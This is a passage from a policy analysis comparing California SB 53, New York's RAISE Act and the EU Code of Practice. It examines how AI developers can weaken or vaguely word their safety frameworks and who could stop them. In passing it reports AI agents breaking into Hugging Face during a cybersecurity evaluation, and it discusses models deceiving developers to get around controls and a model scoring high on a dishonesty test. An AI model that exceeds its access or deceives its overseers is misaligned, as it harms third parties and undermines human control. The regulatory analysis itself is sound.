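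Before release, the Code also requires a company to tell the regulator why it considers the risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would fail. If the company writes that its case depends on a classifier catching at least 90% of attacks, moving the cut-off so that it catches 85% would oblige the company to redo its assessment. If the company changes the model itself, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A company would probably struggle to argue that a classifier isn't part of the model, because the Code calls for signatories to consider the software around a model and to interpret the Code's terms in light of their purpose.

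A developer that builds a better classifier shouldn't have much to fear from this. The Code encourages precise safeguards, such as ones that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting biomedical work.

Each company still proposes its own test of acceptable risk, which is the Code's weak point. The Code also defines best practice as what developers of the most capable models accept as best at the time. If they all loosened their safeguards, the standard might fall too, so the Code may offer little defence against a race.

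Signing is voluntary, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Code isn't binding. The AI Act does bind developers, who must show compliance with it either by following the Code or in some other way. Only the Commission enforces these rules. Its powers to demand information, get access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

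| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026, through the AI Act |
| Duty to publish | Framework, with some redactions | Same | Summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Duty to follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Duty when changing it | Publish text and reasons within 30 days, if material | Same | Record reasons for every update; regulator sees it within five business days |
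| Limit on weakening it | None | None | Must stay state-of-the-art, with acceptable risk |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the AI Act's maximum fine would be $600 million, or eleven days of revenue.

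### Enforcement up to December 2026

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the act's first eleven months. Soon after the act took effect, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release. The Attorney General can sue afterwards, but has to learn about a breach and then prove what an ambiguous sentence meant.

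SB 53 is meant to help with the first of these problems by protecting employees who report violations. Its special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents, so a salesperson who sees an improper exemption granted has to rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This differs from alleging that OpenAI broke its published rules. To win a penalty under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI departed from its framework, failed to publish or send a required document, made a misleading statement, or failed to report an incident properly.

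Even the duty to report is narrow. Most of the act's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This definition excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers agents that escaped from a test of something else.

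The state can also use other laws against developers, because SB 53's duties add to the duties under those laws. A developer that legally rewrote its framework could still face a claim that its safeguards were inadequate, since rewriting the framework doesn't make them adequate. But such a claim usually comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is caused by a biological weapon.

### Separate promises for the regulator

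The laws have also led Anthropic to separate its compliance plan from its voluntary safety policy, which the laws' supporters probably didn't want. To comply with SB 53, the company wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic was the first major developer to present such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It said the framework would cover SB 53 and other regulation, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary.

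California therefore can't directly enforce the policy with the long public history of revisions. When version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause, SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to publish a justification, though it published one anyway. Anthropic had said that the law would ensure developers' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". SB 53 does prevent quiet abandonment, but a company can still abandon a commitment publicly, and can abandon a voluntary one without meeting the act's deadline.

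OpenAI took the same approach in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said its older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, but OpenAI itself judges what is acceptable. The document's tables of dangerous capabilities also don't list the safeguards that each level requires.

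The company's lawyers oversee changes to this legal framework. A board committee sees material updates "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval.

SB 53 can also apply to voluntary policies, because it forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, wherever the company makes them. A developer that advertised a voluntary safeguard while secretly switching it off could break this rule. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and a company that openly changes its voluntary policy hasn't misled anyone.

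### Do penalties reward vague promises?

Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" than its voluntary policy, because it defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular protections. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with. SB 53's penalties may encourage this. The state can punish a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one, so the company's lawyers have a reason to remove anything specific.

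xAI's experience shows why a precise promise is risky. Gallagher reports that a week after setting its 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, the Attorney General would have had a number to show a court. A company that had promised only "appropriate honesty" would have been much safer.

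A fine can be too small to deter companies from breaking their published rules, as Gallagher complains of a $1 million fine, and still encourage them to make those rules vaguer. If loosening a safeguard would earn a company $50 million, a $1 million fine won't stop it. But writing a vaguer framework takes little effort, so even a small fine, along with the legal fees and bad press, is reason enough to do it. A larger fine would deter more breaches but make vagueness even more attractive, unless the law also required specific content.

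Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally required document may let readers keep a detailed version, since a company might strip down the voluntary policy too if it were legally binding. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan described the same reluctance among governments to make strong commitments. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's voluntary risk reports look broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to report to regulators, so the legal and voluntary systems overlap more in their reporting than in the safeguards they promise. The laws also help by requiring companies with no framework to publish one, even if it is thin.

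### Who could stop a loosening in the United States?

Neither state's law lets an official stop a company from weakening its safeguards, partly because stricter laws are hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest proposals had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

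OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would leave the final decision on release with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this plan, under which a federal testing centre would have to evaluate each advanced model before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish evaluations on time.

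Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

These proposals would catch different kinds of loosening. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could refuse a model with weak safeguards, but a developer might loosen an approved model's safeguards a month later unless the approval came with lasting conditions. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could notice a change to a cut-off or a growing list of exemptions. It would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without instruction. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding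 safety standards, so a regulator using its blocking power would have no fixed standard for measuring a decline in safeguards.

### Who should write the rules?

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who has worked in the White House, thinks SB 53's lack of prescribed safeguards may be a strength. Gallagher summarises the argument as saying that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead.

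The history of AI policies supports this well. Magic's benchmark score would be a poor trigger for safety tests today, and Anthropic's old security standard may have distracted staff from more useful fixes. If a legislature had written either rule into law, changing it could have taken years. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations has this weakness, because the act would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power. California anticipated the problem and requires a yearly review of the definition starting in 2027, but the definition will change only if the legislature acts on the advice.

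Ball's argument supports keeping technical details out of statutes, but it doesn't show that each company should write its own rules. Gallagher proposes financial accounting as a model. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body with technical expertise, writes the accounting rules that American companies' auditors apply, and a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board. An AI company under a similar system could still ask for a looser rule, but it would have to persuade people who don't sell its product, and the new rule would also apply to its rivals. That would help with both time inconsistency and a race between companies.

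Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses competing private organisations to work out how to achieve them. Competition might produce better methods, but developers who could choose their overseer might choose the most lenient one. American banks examined by alternating supervisors got easier treatment from one of them, even though the banks could not choose between them. The government would have to check the results closely and withdraw licences from lax overseers.

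Accounting is also easier to standardise. Accountants disagree about how to value an asset, but they all measure it in money, whereas AI developers have no agreed measure of the harm that gets past a safeguard. A standards body could start by setting one test of that harm for all developers and requiring them to report their results before and after loosening any safeguard.

Outside bodies face pressure too. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board to relax the rules that made banks value troubled assets at depressed market prices. The board eased its guidance three weeks later. The market for those assets had broken down, so the change may have been a fair correction, but the banks and their supporters had also been asking for it.
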